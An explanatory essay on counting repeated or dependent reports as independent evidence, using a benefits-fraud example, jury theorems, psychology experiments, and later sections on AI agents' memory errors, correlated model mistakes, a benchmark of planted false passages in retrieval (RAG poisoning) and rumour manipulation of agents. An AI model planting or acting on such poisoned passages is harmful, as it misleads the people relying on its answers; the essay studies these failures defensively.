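Let σ² be the variance (the average squared size) of the statement's error and ν² the variance of each caseworker's own error, and assume that all these errors are unrelated. A single report then has an error variance of σ² + ν². If the agency averages the reports of m caseworkers, their own errors partly cancel and contribute only ν²/m. The statement's error is the same in every report, so averaging does not reduce it:

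variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

The effective number of reports is the number of independent ones, each based on a different statement, that would give an equally accurate average. Averaging k independent reports gives a variance of (σ² + ν²)/k. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for k gives

effective number = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/m) = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here m is the actual number of reports and ρ (rho) is σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of one report's error variance that comes from the source. ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The m reports count as m independent reports if ρ is 0, because the source adds no error, and as only one if ρ is 1, because they are all copies. For any value in between, the effective number rises towards 1/ρ as more people read the document, but never reaches it.

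*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* estimated ρ at 0.33 for a small language model reading invented company memos. At that value, 32 reports are worth about 2.85 independent ones (32/11.23), and adding more reports can never raise the total above about 3.

| Number of reports | Effective number if readers' own errors are unrelated | Effective number if readers' own errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
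| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.48 |
| Upper limit | 3.03 | 1.50 |

Suppose the bank statement is typically wrong by £100 and a caseworker's own error is typically £142, which makes ρ about 0.33. One report will typically be wrong by £174. The average of 32 reports will typically be wrong by about £103, and adding more caseworkers cannot bring this below £100. An agency that treated the 32 reports as independent would expect a typical error of about £31.

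The last column of the table covers readers who also share some of their own errors. Caseworkers who had the same trainer may all mistake a loan for wages, and programs built on the same language model may misread the same phrase. The shared part of these errors does not cancel when the agency averages the reports. If γ (gamma) is the correlation between the readers' own errors, ρ in the formula becomes ρ + γ(1 − ρ). A γ of 0.5 raises this value from 0.33 to 0.665, which halves the upper limit to about 1.5. Beyond the first few readers, the agency would gain far more from a second bank statement than from another caseworker with the same training.

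Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* traces to a 1965 work by Kish. A pollster learns less from ten households on one street than from ten households on ten streets, because neighbours tend to be alike.

The formula is exact if the reports are numerical estimates, their errors are normally distributed with equal variances, and every pair of reports has the same correlation. If some caseworkers are much more accurate than others, or one occasionally makes a huge mistake, a plain average is no longer the best way to combine their reports and the formula is only approximate. The formula also doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no reports such as fraud flags, so an officer with 32 related flags cannot multiply the odds by 8, the flag's likelihood ratio, about 2.85 times.

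### Juries that share their evidence

The Condorcet jury theorem deals with yes-or-no reports. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of a 101-member jury will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

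Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argued that Condorcet's jury theorem does not fit real juries because the jurors all see the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. If the first ten jurors vote to acquit a guilty man, the evidence was probably misleading, and the eleventh is likely to acquit him too.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence, the evidence influences the jurors' votes, and the jurors make unrelated errors in interpreting the evidence. Evidence is misleading if even an ideal observer would reach the wrong verdict from it, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Dietrich and List proved that as the number of jurors grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, because more jurors can correct one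 another's misinterpretations but not the evidence itself.

Earlier models let jurors influence one another, for example by following an opinion leader. As long as the votes were not too highly correlated, the majority's chance of being right still approached certainty as the jury grew, but more slowly. The difference is that each juror in those models still had some separate access to the truth.

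The same model applies to caseworkers at the benefits agency. Suppose an ideal reading of the claim data would point to fraud for 80 per cent of fraudsters and 10 per cent of honest claimants, and each caseworker interprets the data correctly 90 per cent of the time. One caseworker will then say "fraud" about 74 per cent of fraudsters (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 18 per cent of honest claimants (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), for a likelihood ratio of 4.1. Two caseworkers will both say it about 65 per cent of fraudsters and 9 per cent of honest claimants, for a ratio of 7.2. With 2 per cent of claimants committing fraud, the probabilities are:

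| Caseworkers who all say "fraud" | Probability of fraud if they read the same data | Probability if an officer treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 14.0% | More than 99.9% |

The second caseworker is worth consulting because he may catch a misreading by the first. By the third, almost all the remaining doubt comes from the data, which wrongly suggest fraud for too many honest people. Even an ideal reading of the data has a likelihood ratio of only 8, so further agreement can never raise the probability of fraud above 14 per cent.

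Dietrich and List apply this result to criminal trials. If a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95 per cent, and the shared evidence cannot support a probability that high, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction. In a large enough jury, the size of the majority also stops mattering. If jurors interpret the evidence correctly 90 per cent of the time, a unanimous vote and a 90 per cent majority justify almost the same confidence in the defendant's guilt.

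Their model assumes that every juror is more likely than not to interpret any body of evidence correctly, which may be too optimistic. For example, most people who compare photographs of two lookalikes might wrongly conclude that both show the same man. Asking more people would then make a wrong majority more likely.

### Witnesses and followers

Philosophers have studied the same problem in witness testimony. Olsson (2002) and Bovens and Hartmann (2002) used probability to examine when agreement between witnesses, or between repeated instrument readings, is genuine corroboration. Some invented figures show why such agreement can be persuasive.

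Suppose one of 100 people committed a robbery. A witness names the right person 30 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If she names Smith, there is a 30 per cent chance that he did it. If a second, equally reliable witness independently names Smith, the chance rises to 95 per cent, because two people who are guessing will seldom pick the same person out of 100. If the second witness is only repeating what he heard from the first, the chance remains 30 per cent.

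The calculation also depends on the witnesses' mistakes being spread across different people. If half of each witness's mistakes fall on one man who resembles the robber, both will name that man about 12 per cent of the time and the robber 9 per cent of the time, even if they have never spoken to each other.

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined what an outsider should make of agreement among experts, some of whom may be following others. His argument turns on whether the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. Once someone has counted the first opinion, the second has a likelihood ratio of

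P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

A devoted follower always agrees with his leader, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees 80 per cent of the time whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument Goldman gives for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that followers often think about whom they follow and what they repeat, and that when they do, their agreement can count as evidence. Barnett describes Lackey's objection in *Belief Dependence* and replies with examples of students cheating in a logic exam.

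In one example, Chad copies Beth's answers to yes-or-no questions but checks them. Beth gets five in six right, and Chad corrects half of her mistakes without spoiling any right answers. He always agrees with her when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that an answer is right from 83 per cent to 91. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would have a ratio of 5 and raise the probability to 96 per cent. Lackey is therefore right about followers who check, but this does not contradict Goldman, because such a follower can tell some right answers from wrong ones.

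Lackey's other example is harder. Chad does not check any answers, but he decides whether Beth is a good student before copying her. Suppose an outsider thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good student, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her answers then have a 70 per cent chance of being right. If Chad can tell which she is and copies only good students, seeing him copy her raises the chance to 90 per cent. Barnett replies that the new evidence is Chad's favourable opinion of Beth. If the outsider already knew that opinion, he would put the chance at 90 per cent before Chad copied anything, and the copying would not raise it.

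Barnett's reply also applies to shared databases. If the housing office accepts fraud flags only from programs it has tested, that acceptance is a reason to trust the benefits agency's program. But an officer should count that acceptance only once, when he decides how reliable the program is. The housing office accepts the program's correct and incorrect flags alike, so finding a flag in its files gives no further evidence about the particular claimant.

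Barnett proposes that a second opinion is completely dependent on the first, and adds nothing to it, if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. He recognises that a less predictable opinion can also be worthless. Chad might roll a die before each question, write the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and copy her answer otherwise. Nobody could predict his answers with certainty, and he would still be right more often than wrong, but his answers would be worthless to someone who had seen Beth's. Goldman's ratio covers this case directly, because Chad has a five in six chance of agreeing with Beth whether she is right or wrong.

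People's judgments can also be completely dependent without any copying. Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and one from its strut, each right 90 per cent of the time. Dawn uses the first method and judges a chicken to be female, while millions of others use the second and judge it to be male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions were bound to agree, so their judgments count as one and an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Likewise, if ten agencies run the same program on the same claim data, their results count as one piece of evidence, even if none has seen another's files.

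### Combining estimates when the dependence is unknown

Often nobody knows how far two sources depend on each other. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious way to combine numerical estimates in this situation, called covariance intersection. If the estimates have error variances V₁ and V₂, someone who knew that the errors were unrelated could calculate the combined variance V from

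1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Covariance intersection instead uses

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined estimate is an average in which the first estimate counts in proportion to w/V₁ and the second in proportion to (1 − w)/V₂. Because the weights w and 1 − w add up to 1, the method never credits the two estimates with more than one report's worth of precision in total.

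Suppose two caseworkers estimate a claimant's income, and each is typically wrong by £174. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by £123. In the worst case, their errors are identical and the average will typically be wrong by £174. Covariance intersection uses the worst-case figure, so it never overstates the average's accuracy, whatever the correlation. This protection depends on the caseworkers knowing how accurate they are. If each is actually wrong by £300, £174 will be too low for the average as well.

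Covariance intersection leaves some real evidence unused. When there is only one quantity to estimate, it can do no better than the more accurate of the two estimates. It is more useful when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one radar locates a ship with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction, which is better overall than either radar alone. If the errors were in fact unrelated, combining the estimates as independent would have given a variance of 0.8 in each direction.

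Knowing even part of how the sources are connected can reduce this loss. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* cites a 2026 extension by Pedroso, Batista and Heemels that uses partial knowledge of what the estimates share, and suggests that records of where evidence came from could supply that knowledge.

Covariance intersection does not apply to yes-or-no flags, but an officer could follow the same policy by counting any number of matching flags as one. This rule of thumb can still overstate the evidence. If two programs as accurate as the agency's tended to catch different fraudsters but wrongly flagged the same honest people, two matching flags could have a likelihood ratio as low as 6, less than the 8 of a single flag. The rule can also be far too cautious. If three flags came from independent programs, an officer following it would put the probability of fraud at 14 per cent when it was 91 per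 cent.

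## Why people and institutions count repetition as support

To discount a copied report, an officer has to notice where it came from and then let that change his opinion. In experiments, people often notice that several reports share a source and are still almost as convinced as if each report had come from a separate source. Later research has found conditions in which people are better at discounting the repeated reports.

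### Agreement traced to one source

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 people. In the first, participants read invented news articles and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The third group read one article on each side.

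Citing one expert in four optimistic articles instead of one raised readers' confidence by 13 points, almost as much as citing four experts. The articles all gave the same information, so a reader who gave repetition no weight would have gained no confidence from the extra three. The pattern held even among people who later picked out every expert correctly from a list, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

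| Experiment | Rise in confidence when the articles cited different sources | Rise when they cited one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with readers asked to recall the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| News articles, read by people who had just said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
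| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first three experiments, the two kinds of agreement differed by an average of 2 points. Allowing for chance, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than 5 points. It would have been about 14 if readers had ignored repetition altogether.

Before the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues asked participants which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose articles with different sources, 16 per cent chose articles that all cited the same one, and a third thought them equally believable. The table shows only the people who chose different sources. Their ratings differed by 6 points, which was not statistically significant, so they seem to have ignored their own principle. But the two groups compared had only about 80 people in total, so the result is compatible with anything from no discount for a shared source to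 one of about 15 points.

People did discount repetition in the bear experiment, where the sources were students who said whether they had seen the animal. If one student saw a bear, it makes little difference how many articles quote her. Economic forecasts are less straightforward. Readers may suppose that four journalists chose the same economist because she was the best available, which would give the repetition some value. They may also suppose that four different economists all relied on the same official statistics, which would make their agreement worth less. Either assumption narrows the gap between four articles quoting one economist and four quoting different ones, so treating them alike is not necessarily a mistake. An earlier paper on this research, *Any consensus will do* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2018), left open whether people ought to discount repetition at all.

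### Double counting with a known correct answer

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) ruled out both assumptions by using computers as the sources and telling participants exactly how each report was produced. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, had to guess the number of items in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers each made an estimate, and their errors were unrelated, so the best guess was the average of the four estimates.

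In one round, four computers gave estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw these four numbers. Others saw the 12 and reports from three intermediary computers, each of which had averaged the 12 with one of the other estimates, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling each report and subtracting 12 recovers the other three estimates. Someone who averages the four displayed numbers instead gets about 9.9, because the first computer's estimate now has 62.5 per cent of the weight rather than 25.

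Enke and Zimmermann measured this double counting with a number, χ (the Greek letter chi):

answer = correct average + χ × 3/8 × (first estimate − average of the other three)

χ is 0 for a participant who corrects for the overlap and 1 for one who averages the reports as they stand. In the Enke and Zimmermann experiment, the median was 0.68 for people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for people who saw separate ones. At 0.68, the first computer's estimate gets about half the weight, twice what it should. Few people were close to 0.68, however, because most either corrected for the overlap or ignored it almost completely. People with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test tended to double count less.

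Lack of information cannot explain the result, since everyone had first passed a test that involved calculating what the intermediaries would report. When the researchers tripled the payment for accuracy, participants spent longer on the task but double counted just as much.

The double counting disappeared when the researchers reduced the task to two computers and one intermediary. That version was unusually easy because participants could answer correctly by copying the intermediary's report. When the researchers added two more intermediaries, which passed on further reports from the same two computers, the median χ rose to 0.25, even though the correct answer took no more arithmetic.

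In another version, Enke and Zimmermann switched participants between separate and overlapping reports and told them to watch for which kind they had. This reduced the average χ from 0.54 to 0.29. They concluded that people can do the arithmetic but often fail to notice the overlap or think through what it means. If so, a case file with twenty entries is likely to cause more double counting than one with two, even if all twenty come from the same source.

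Experience may not reduce double counting either. In a related experiment, participants traded assets using overlapping reports and learned the true value after every round, but their double counting barely decreased. Caseworkers usually get much less feedback.

### Repetition as a source of influence

A small amount of double counting can grow when people keep exchanging opinions. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled a group whose members talk repeatedly and don't discount information they have heard before. In their model, a member's influence on the group's opinion depends on how well connected the member is, as well as how accurate.

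Suppose the benefits agency and three other offices each estimate a claimant's monthly income. The agency estimates £2,000, and the other three each estimate £1,000. If all four estimates are equally accurate, the best estimate is their average, £1,250. The agency hears the other three offices' figures, but they hear only the agency's. Each of the four then repeatedly replaces its own figure with the average of that figure and those it hears.

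| Round | Agency's estimate | Each other office's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| 1 | £1,250 | £1,500 |
| 2 | £1,438 | £1,375 |
| 3 | £1,391 | £1,406 |
| Eventually | £1,400 | £1,400 |

The agency has the best estimate after one round but abandons it when three offices report £1,500. It treats their reports as new evidence of a higher income, although the offices raised their figures only because of the agency's own £2,000. The agency's original estimate ends up with 40 per cent of the weight instead of 25. The extra weight comes entirely from the agency's position, since its estimate was no more accurate than the others. A widely shared database could gain influence over many offices in the same way.

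### When people discount repetition

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) argued in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* that people treat repetition of a single source like agreement among separate sources when they are unsure whether the separate sources are independent. A press release from their university, UNSW, *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), describes their three experiments. In the first, they repeated the test with articles about a tax policy, but told some of the people who read about different sources that those sources had used different data and methods. These readers found the agreement more convincing than repetition of a single source.

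The other two experiments, with 200 and 365 people, used invented social-media posts about an election. Several posts predicted the same winner, citing either one polling company or several that had clearly worked separately. Again, people found separate polls more convincing, but they still gave some weight to the repeated one. Telling readers that sources are separate can make them trust genuine agreement more without making them trust repetition less. For a confirmation loop, reducing trust in repetition matters more.

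It may also matter whether the people repeating a claim seem to have relied on the source they cite. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, showed participants four posts that cited either the same source or four different ones. In two experiments the number of sources made no difference. In a third, where the people posting said they had read the study they cited and based their opinion on it, the number did seem to matter. But the evidence for this is weak, because a statistical model that included the number of sources predicted the ratings only very slightly better than one without it. Separate sources also seemed more persuasive only when the posts supported a claim, and less persuasive when they opposed it.

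People differ in whether they find agreement more persuasive when it comes from separate sources. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) asked 75 people to judge 60 claims each, showing four posts about every claim. Nearly everyone was more persuaded when the posts agreed than when they were evenly split. On average, agreement based on separate sources changed opinions by only 2 points more than agreement based on a single source. But 22 per cent of participants were clearly more persuaded by separate sources, typically by 9 points, while 8 per cent were more persuaded by a single shared source, by about the same amount. The other 70 per cent showed no clear preference. Most of the 78 participants in the same researchers' later article, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, were also insensitive to the difference.

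The 2024 study also casts doubt on one explanation of the bear experiment, that people notice shared sources when a claim is easy to verify. The study tested claims ranging from events somebody could have witnessed to matters of taste, and participants' preference for separate sources was about equally strong for all of them.

People seem to stop becoming more confident once the same source has been repeated enough. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people one post for and one against genetically modified crops, followed by nine more on one side. Confidence rose after the first three extra posts whether they cited one expert or several. After that, it levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but kept rising for those who saw new ones. A second experiment with posts against the crops had similar results.

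This limits the damage from repetition but doesn't undo it, because people kept the confidence they had gained from the first few repeated posts. The researchers also excluded participants who misremembered a single expert as several, and a reader who made that mistake with a real file might keep growing more confident with every entry.

### Repetition by someone who checked

The 8 per cent who preferred a shared source may have had a good reason. If four people each read several studies and all chose to cite the same one, their choice is some evidence that the study is good.

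Repetition supports a claim only if the person repeating it is more likely to reject it when it is false, as Chad was when he corrected some of Beth's mistakes while copying her answers. A journalist who asks an expert for her data and drops the story if they look weak is checking the claim. The nightly transfer of the benefits agency's fraud flags involves no such check. A caseworker checks the claim if she reads the claimant's bank statements before writing that he is known for irregularities, but readers who see only her letter cannot tell whether she did. They may trust her as much as they would the careful journalist.

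### Rules that require two sources

None of these experiments tested officials working with real records. The participants were students or online volunteers, who had little at stake and usually no special knowledge of the subject. An experienced investigator may know which databases copy from one another. On the other hand, the experiments generally named the source of every report, while an official record may not name any. It is therefore unclear whether officials would double count more than the volunteers or less. Researchers could find out by giving caseworkers realistic files in which matching entries were either copies or the results of separate investigations, and varying whether the files showed where each entry came from. (Research on reviewers who see a program's answer first is closer to real work, but it mostly concerns the influence of one answer rather than the counting of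 several.)

Organisations often try to prevent errors by requiring two sources or indicators before anyone acts. Suppose the benefits agency may stop a claimant's payments only if two indicators suggest fraud. If the second indicator is a flag from an independent program, 226 people lose their payments, including 98 who are honest. If it is the housing office's high-risk rating for arrears, which that office gives to everyone with a fraud flag, the rule protects nobody, and all 1,140 flagged claimants lose their payments, including 980 who are honest. Requiring two different types of indicator would not help, because a fraud flag and an arrears rating already look like different types.

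A rule like this can also stop working without anyone changing it. If the housing office originally made its ratings without seeing the flags, requiring two indicators may have been a useful safeguard. After the offices connect their databases, the same rule can be met with much less evidence.

In a gang database, a single observation can count twice. For years, police could add someone to California's shared database, CalGang, if he met two criteria from a list. The list included associating with documented gang members and spending time in gang areas, so an officer who saw a young man talking to a listed neighbour on a street corner in a gang area might record both. The first criterion also uses one person's record as evidence against another, so if police had listed the neighbour by mistake, that mistake would count against the young man too.

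Intelligence services have a stricter standard for confirmation, at least in their written rules. NATO forces have long graded reports on a scale that gives its highest credibility mark only to information confirmed by other sources. But an analyst must know where the other reports came from to apply this standard properly. The French statement about Niger, for example, would have looked like confirmation to anyone who did not know that it was reportedly based on the same forged papers.

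Detroit's rule on face searches is more practical. Under it, a face match and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest, though they would satisfy a rule that required any two pieces of evidence. The benefits agency could similarly list combinations that count as one indicator, such as a fraud flag and a housing rating based on it. To keep the list up to date, the agency would need to know which of its systems use one another's data.

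## Confirmation loops among AI agents

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by choosing an action, observing the result and then choosing the next action. Organisations already use such agents to process documents and answer customers, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. One of its examples is a claims-processing pipeline in which a single organisation runs all the agents. In such a pipeline, a whole confirmation loop could take place before a person opens the file.

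Suppose a benefits agency uses AI agents. One agent reads a claimant's bank statement, which shows some cash deposits, and notes that he "has undeclared income". The agent may save this note in its memory and find it again next month. Another agent may search the agency's files and retrieve the note, a summary of the note and a letter based on the summary. Or the agency may have five agents read the same bank statement and vote. In each case, evidence from a single bank statement can look like several independent findings.

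### An agent's own memory

A language model does not remember earlier tasks by itself, so developers often give an agent a store of notes that it can search and add to. One of the errors that the paper *MemGuard* (2026) lists in such stores is an unjustified inference saved as a fact. Information about the strength of the evidence is lost, as it is when a fraud score is reduced to a flag. An agent that later retrieves the note "has undeclared income" cannot tell that the evidence was a few cash deposits.

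Many systems also have the model condense or rewrite its notes as it works. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term *self-consistency bias* for a false claim that survives rewriting because it was already in the notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports results in which rewriting did harm, although designers often assume that it can't.

Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects. Suppose the agency's agent has saved the rule that cash deposits mean undeclared work, and has followed it in twenty cases. If somebody deletes the rule, the records of those cases remain. An agent that looks through them for lessons may write the same rule again, now with twenty cases that seem to support it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

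They compared several kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, using three language models. The agents practised for ten rounds, and the researchers tested them on tasks they had not practised. The averages of the nine results for each design are:

| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory of earlier tasks | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries inferred from earlier tasks | 49.0% |
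| Records of earlier tasks and the rules inferred from them | 49.3% |
| Records of earlier tasks only | 53.5% |
| Records only, with advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory helped on average, but agents did better with records of what had happened than with their own conclusions. Error reproduction could explain the difference, as could the loss of detail when an agent condenses a long record into a rule, and the success rates cannot distinguish between the two. Wang and colleagues found associations between old rules and later ones, but they describe these only as consistent with error reproduction. Errors could still be reproduced after the rules are discarded, because the records contain whatever the agent did while following them.

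Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied how a memory changes over a longer period. Their agent repeatedly retrieved a few entries, answered a question from them and saved the answer as a new entry, without ever deleting anything. A rough calculation shows when a rare falsehood will spread in such a memory. If a small share f of the entries are false and the agent retrieves k at a time, about k × f of its retrievals will include a false entry. If it copies that entry with probability c, the share of false answers among its new entries will be about c × k × f. This is larger than f, so the falsehood spreads, if

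c > 1/k

An agent that retrieves five entries at a time will therefore spread a falsehood if it copies a lone false entry more than one time in five. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold, 1/k, where k is the number of entries retrieved. It correctly predicted whether the share of false entries would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs with real facts.

Most runs moved towards a memory of all true or all false entries, and few settled at a roughly even mix. Among 220 runs that began with 90 per cent of entries false, only 3.6 per cent ended with between 31 and 51 per cent false. If the final shares had been spread evenly, 20.6 per cent of runs would have fallen in that range.

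The models' own knowledge gave them limited protection against copying false answers. When every retrieved entry gave the same false answer, the models copied it 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best. An agent normally knows nothing about a benefit claimant beyond the file, so it would probably behave more as the models did with unfamiliar facts.

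Chen and colleagues found that letting an agent save only answers that passed a consistency check made matters worse. With every model, 99.3 per cent of the memory ended up false, because the check favoured the existing majority. Adding verified entries helped, and adding them early mattered more than adding many. These figures come from an agent that retrieved entries at random. Ranking entries by similarity to the question, as real systems commonly do, changed the share of runs that ended almost entirely false by 50 percentage points, so the exact figures will not carry over to an ordinary system.

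### Several versions of one document

Many systems search a collection of documents and pass the closest matches to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. If six newspapers have rewritten one press release, the model may receive six articles that agree.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested a hostile version of this, in which somebody has planted false passages in the collection. For each of 500 questions, a model received ten passages. Six supported the same false answer, two supported the right one and two were filler. The researchers compared six nearly identical false passages with six that differed in wording:

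| The model's response | Six near-identical passages | Six differently worded passages |
|---|---|---|
| The planted false answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| The right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model gave the planted false answer almost six times as often when the copies varied in wording as when they were nearly identical. Near-identical copies still made it less accurate. With them, it usually gave no answer or an unrelated one, whereas with ordinary search results it answered about 45 per cent of a larger set of questions correctly.

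The comparison used only one model, from 2024. The reworded passages may also have differed in their details, so the model may have responded to what looked like extra evidence as well as to the varied wording. A reader of six rewritten press releases could make the same mistake, though Lee and Kim did not test this kind of ordinary rewriting.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Marc Bara measured the harm of counting such reports as independent, using memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue, a second division's revenue as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth on the previous quarter. For example, a memo might give the first division's revenue as 200, the second's as 60 per cent of that, and the third's as 10 per cent growth from 150. The memos did not include the total, in this case 485,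 so a small language model had to calculate it.

The memos were imperfect evidence, like the bank statement in the earlier example. The average company's true revenue was about 500, and a memo's total typically differed from the true figure by 50. Because the companies were invented, the model couldn't have learned their revenue in training. When Bara gave the model only a company's name, its estimates were far worse than guessing the average.

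For 300 test companies, Bara combined different numbers of the model's estimates and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. One method treated all the estimates as independent. Another allowed for the memo they had in common, using the formula for the effective number of reports. Their ranges contained the true revenue this often:

| Evidence | Method that assumes independence | Method that allows for the shared memo |
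|---|---|---|
| 1 report on 1 memo | 94.0% | 94% |
| 16 reports on 1 memo | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 32 reports on 1 memo | 26.3% | At least 85% |
| 16 reports on 16 memos | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With a single memo, extra reports greatly reduced the first method's estimated error but hardly improved its accuracy. The typical error fell only from about 96 with one report to about 87 with the average of 32, for which the method's own estimate was about 15. With sixteen memos and one report on each, the two methods performed equally well, with a typical error of about 23.

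Even the method that allowed for the shared memo was somewhat overconfident, because it assumed that the model made a fresh, unrelated mistake at each reading. In fact, the correlation between its reading errors was 0.719, so a model that misunderstood a growth figure once was likely to misunderstand it in much the same way again. In the formula for readers who share some of their errors, this raises ρ, the correlation between two reports' total errors, from 0.33 to

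0.33 + 0.719 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.81

and the effective number of reports is then

32 / (1 + 0.81 × 31) = 1.2

Thirty-two reports are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 2.85 if the reading errors had been unrelated. When Bara included the correlation in his calculation, between 94 and 95 per cent of the ranges contained the true revenue, regardless of the number of reports.

Bara estimated the correlation from 100 other companies rather than fitting it to the test results. But he tried this correction only after the simpler method had failed, and he presents it as exploratory. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* is a preprint by a single author, and its experiments involve one small model and one kind of artificial document. Bara considered a larger model but could not use it because it lacked the setting he needed to make repeated readings vary. He also did not test what happens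 when one agent passes its report to the next. The figure of 0.719 could be quite different for another model or task.

A more accurate model would not solve the problem, because all 32 of its reports would still share the memo's own error.

### Five analysts and a judge

Bara's documents were numerical and contained only random errors. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six real news events. For each rumour, they assembled social-media posts that were individually accurate but together suggested something the posts did not establish.

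Five copies of a model, acting as analysts, each read a set of posts and reported what had happened, without knowing which rumour the researchers were testing. Each then learned the rumour and said whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. In one example, posts about a siege at a café in Sydney mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people. Three of the five analysts concluded that there were 13 hostages.

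The researchers then tried two ways of reaching a joint decision. Under a majority vote, the groups accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 per cent of the rumours, depending on the type of model. Under a judge, another language model that saw the original posts as well as the five analysts' reports, they accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 per cent. The judge sometimes helped, as when it rejected a claim about a gunman's religion that four of the five analysts had accepted. But it accepted a claim that there were 13 hostages in the café, although it could have checked the posts.

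The vote failed both because the analysts shared errors and because they were usually wrong. If each analyst had accepted 70 per cent of the rumours and their mistakes had been unrelated, a majority of five would have accepted 84 per cent. The vote is most misleading to someone who sees only its result and takes five matching reports as five separate checks of the facts.

Hu and colleagues did not test a judge that saw only the posts. Such a judge might have accepted just as many rumours, so it is also unclear how much the analysts' reports influenced the judge. The judge was a small model and many of the analysts were small or are now outdated, so newer models may do better.

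In a further test, the researchers warned models when no single post directly supported a claim and let them answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the test contained 158 rumours and 80 claims that were not rumours, so a model that accepted none of the claims would have scored 66 per cent. With the warning, the models scored 68.3 to 76.8 per cent when the posts used fictional names, and less when they used real ones. Much of the improvement may have come from the models becoming more cautious about all claims.

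### Different models with the same mistakes

An organisation might hope to avoid these problems by asking models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how different such models are. It uses the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

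When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent on Hugging Face, compared with the 33 and 13 per cent expected from random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. But it makes no difference to someone who counts the models' agreement as evidence whether they share an error because of common training or because the question is misleading.

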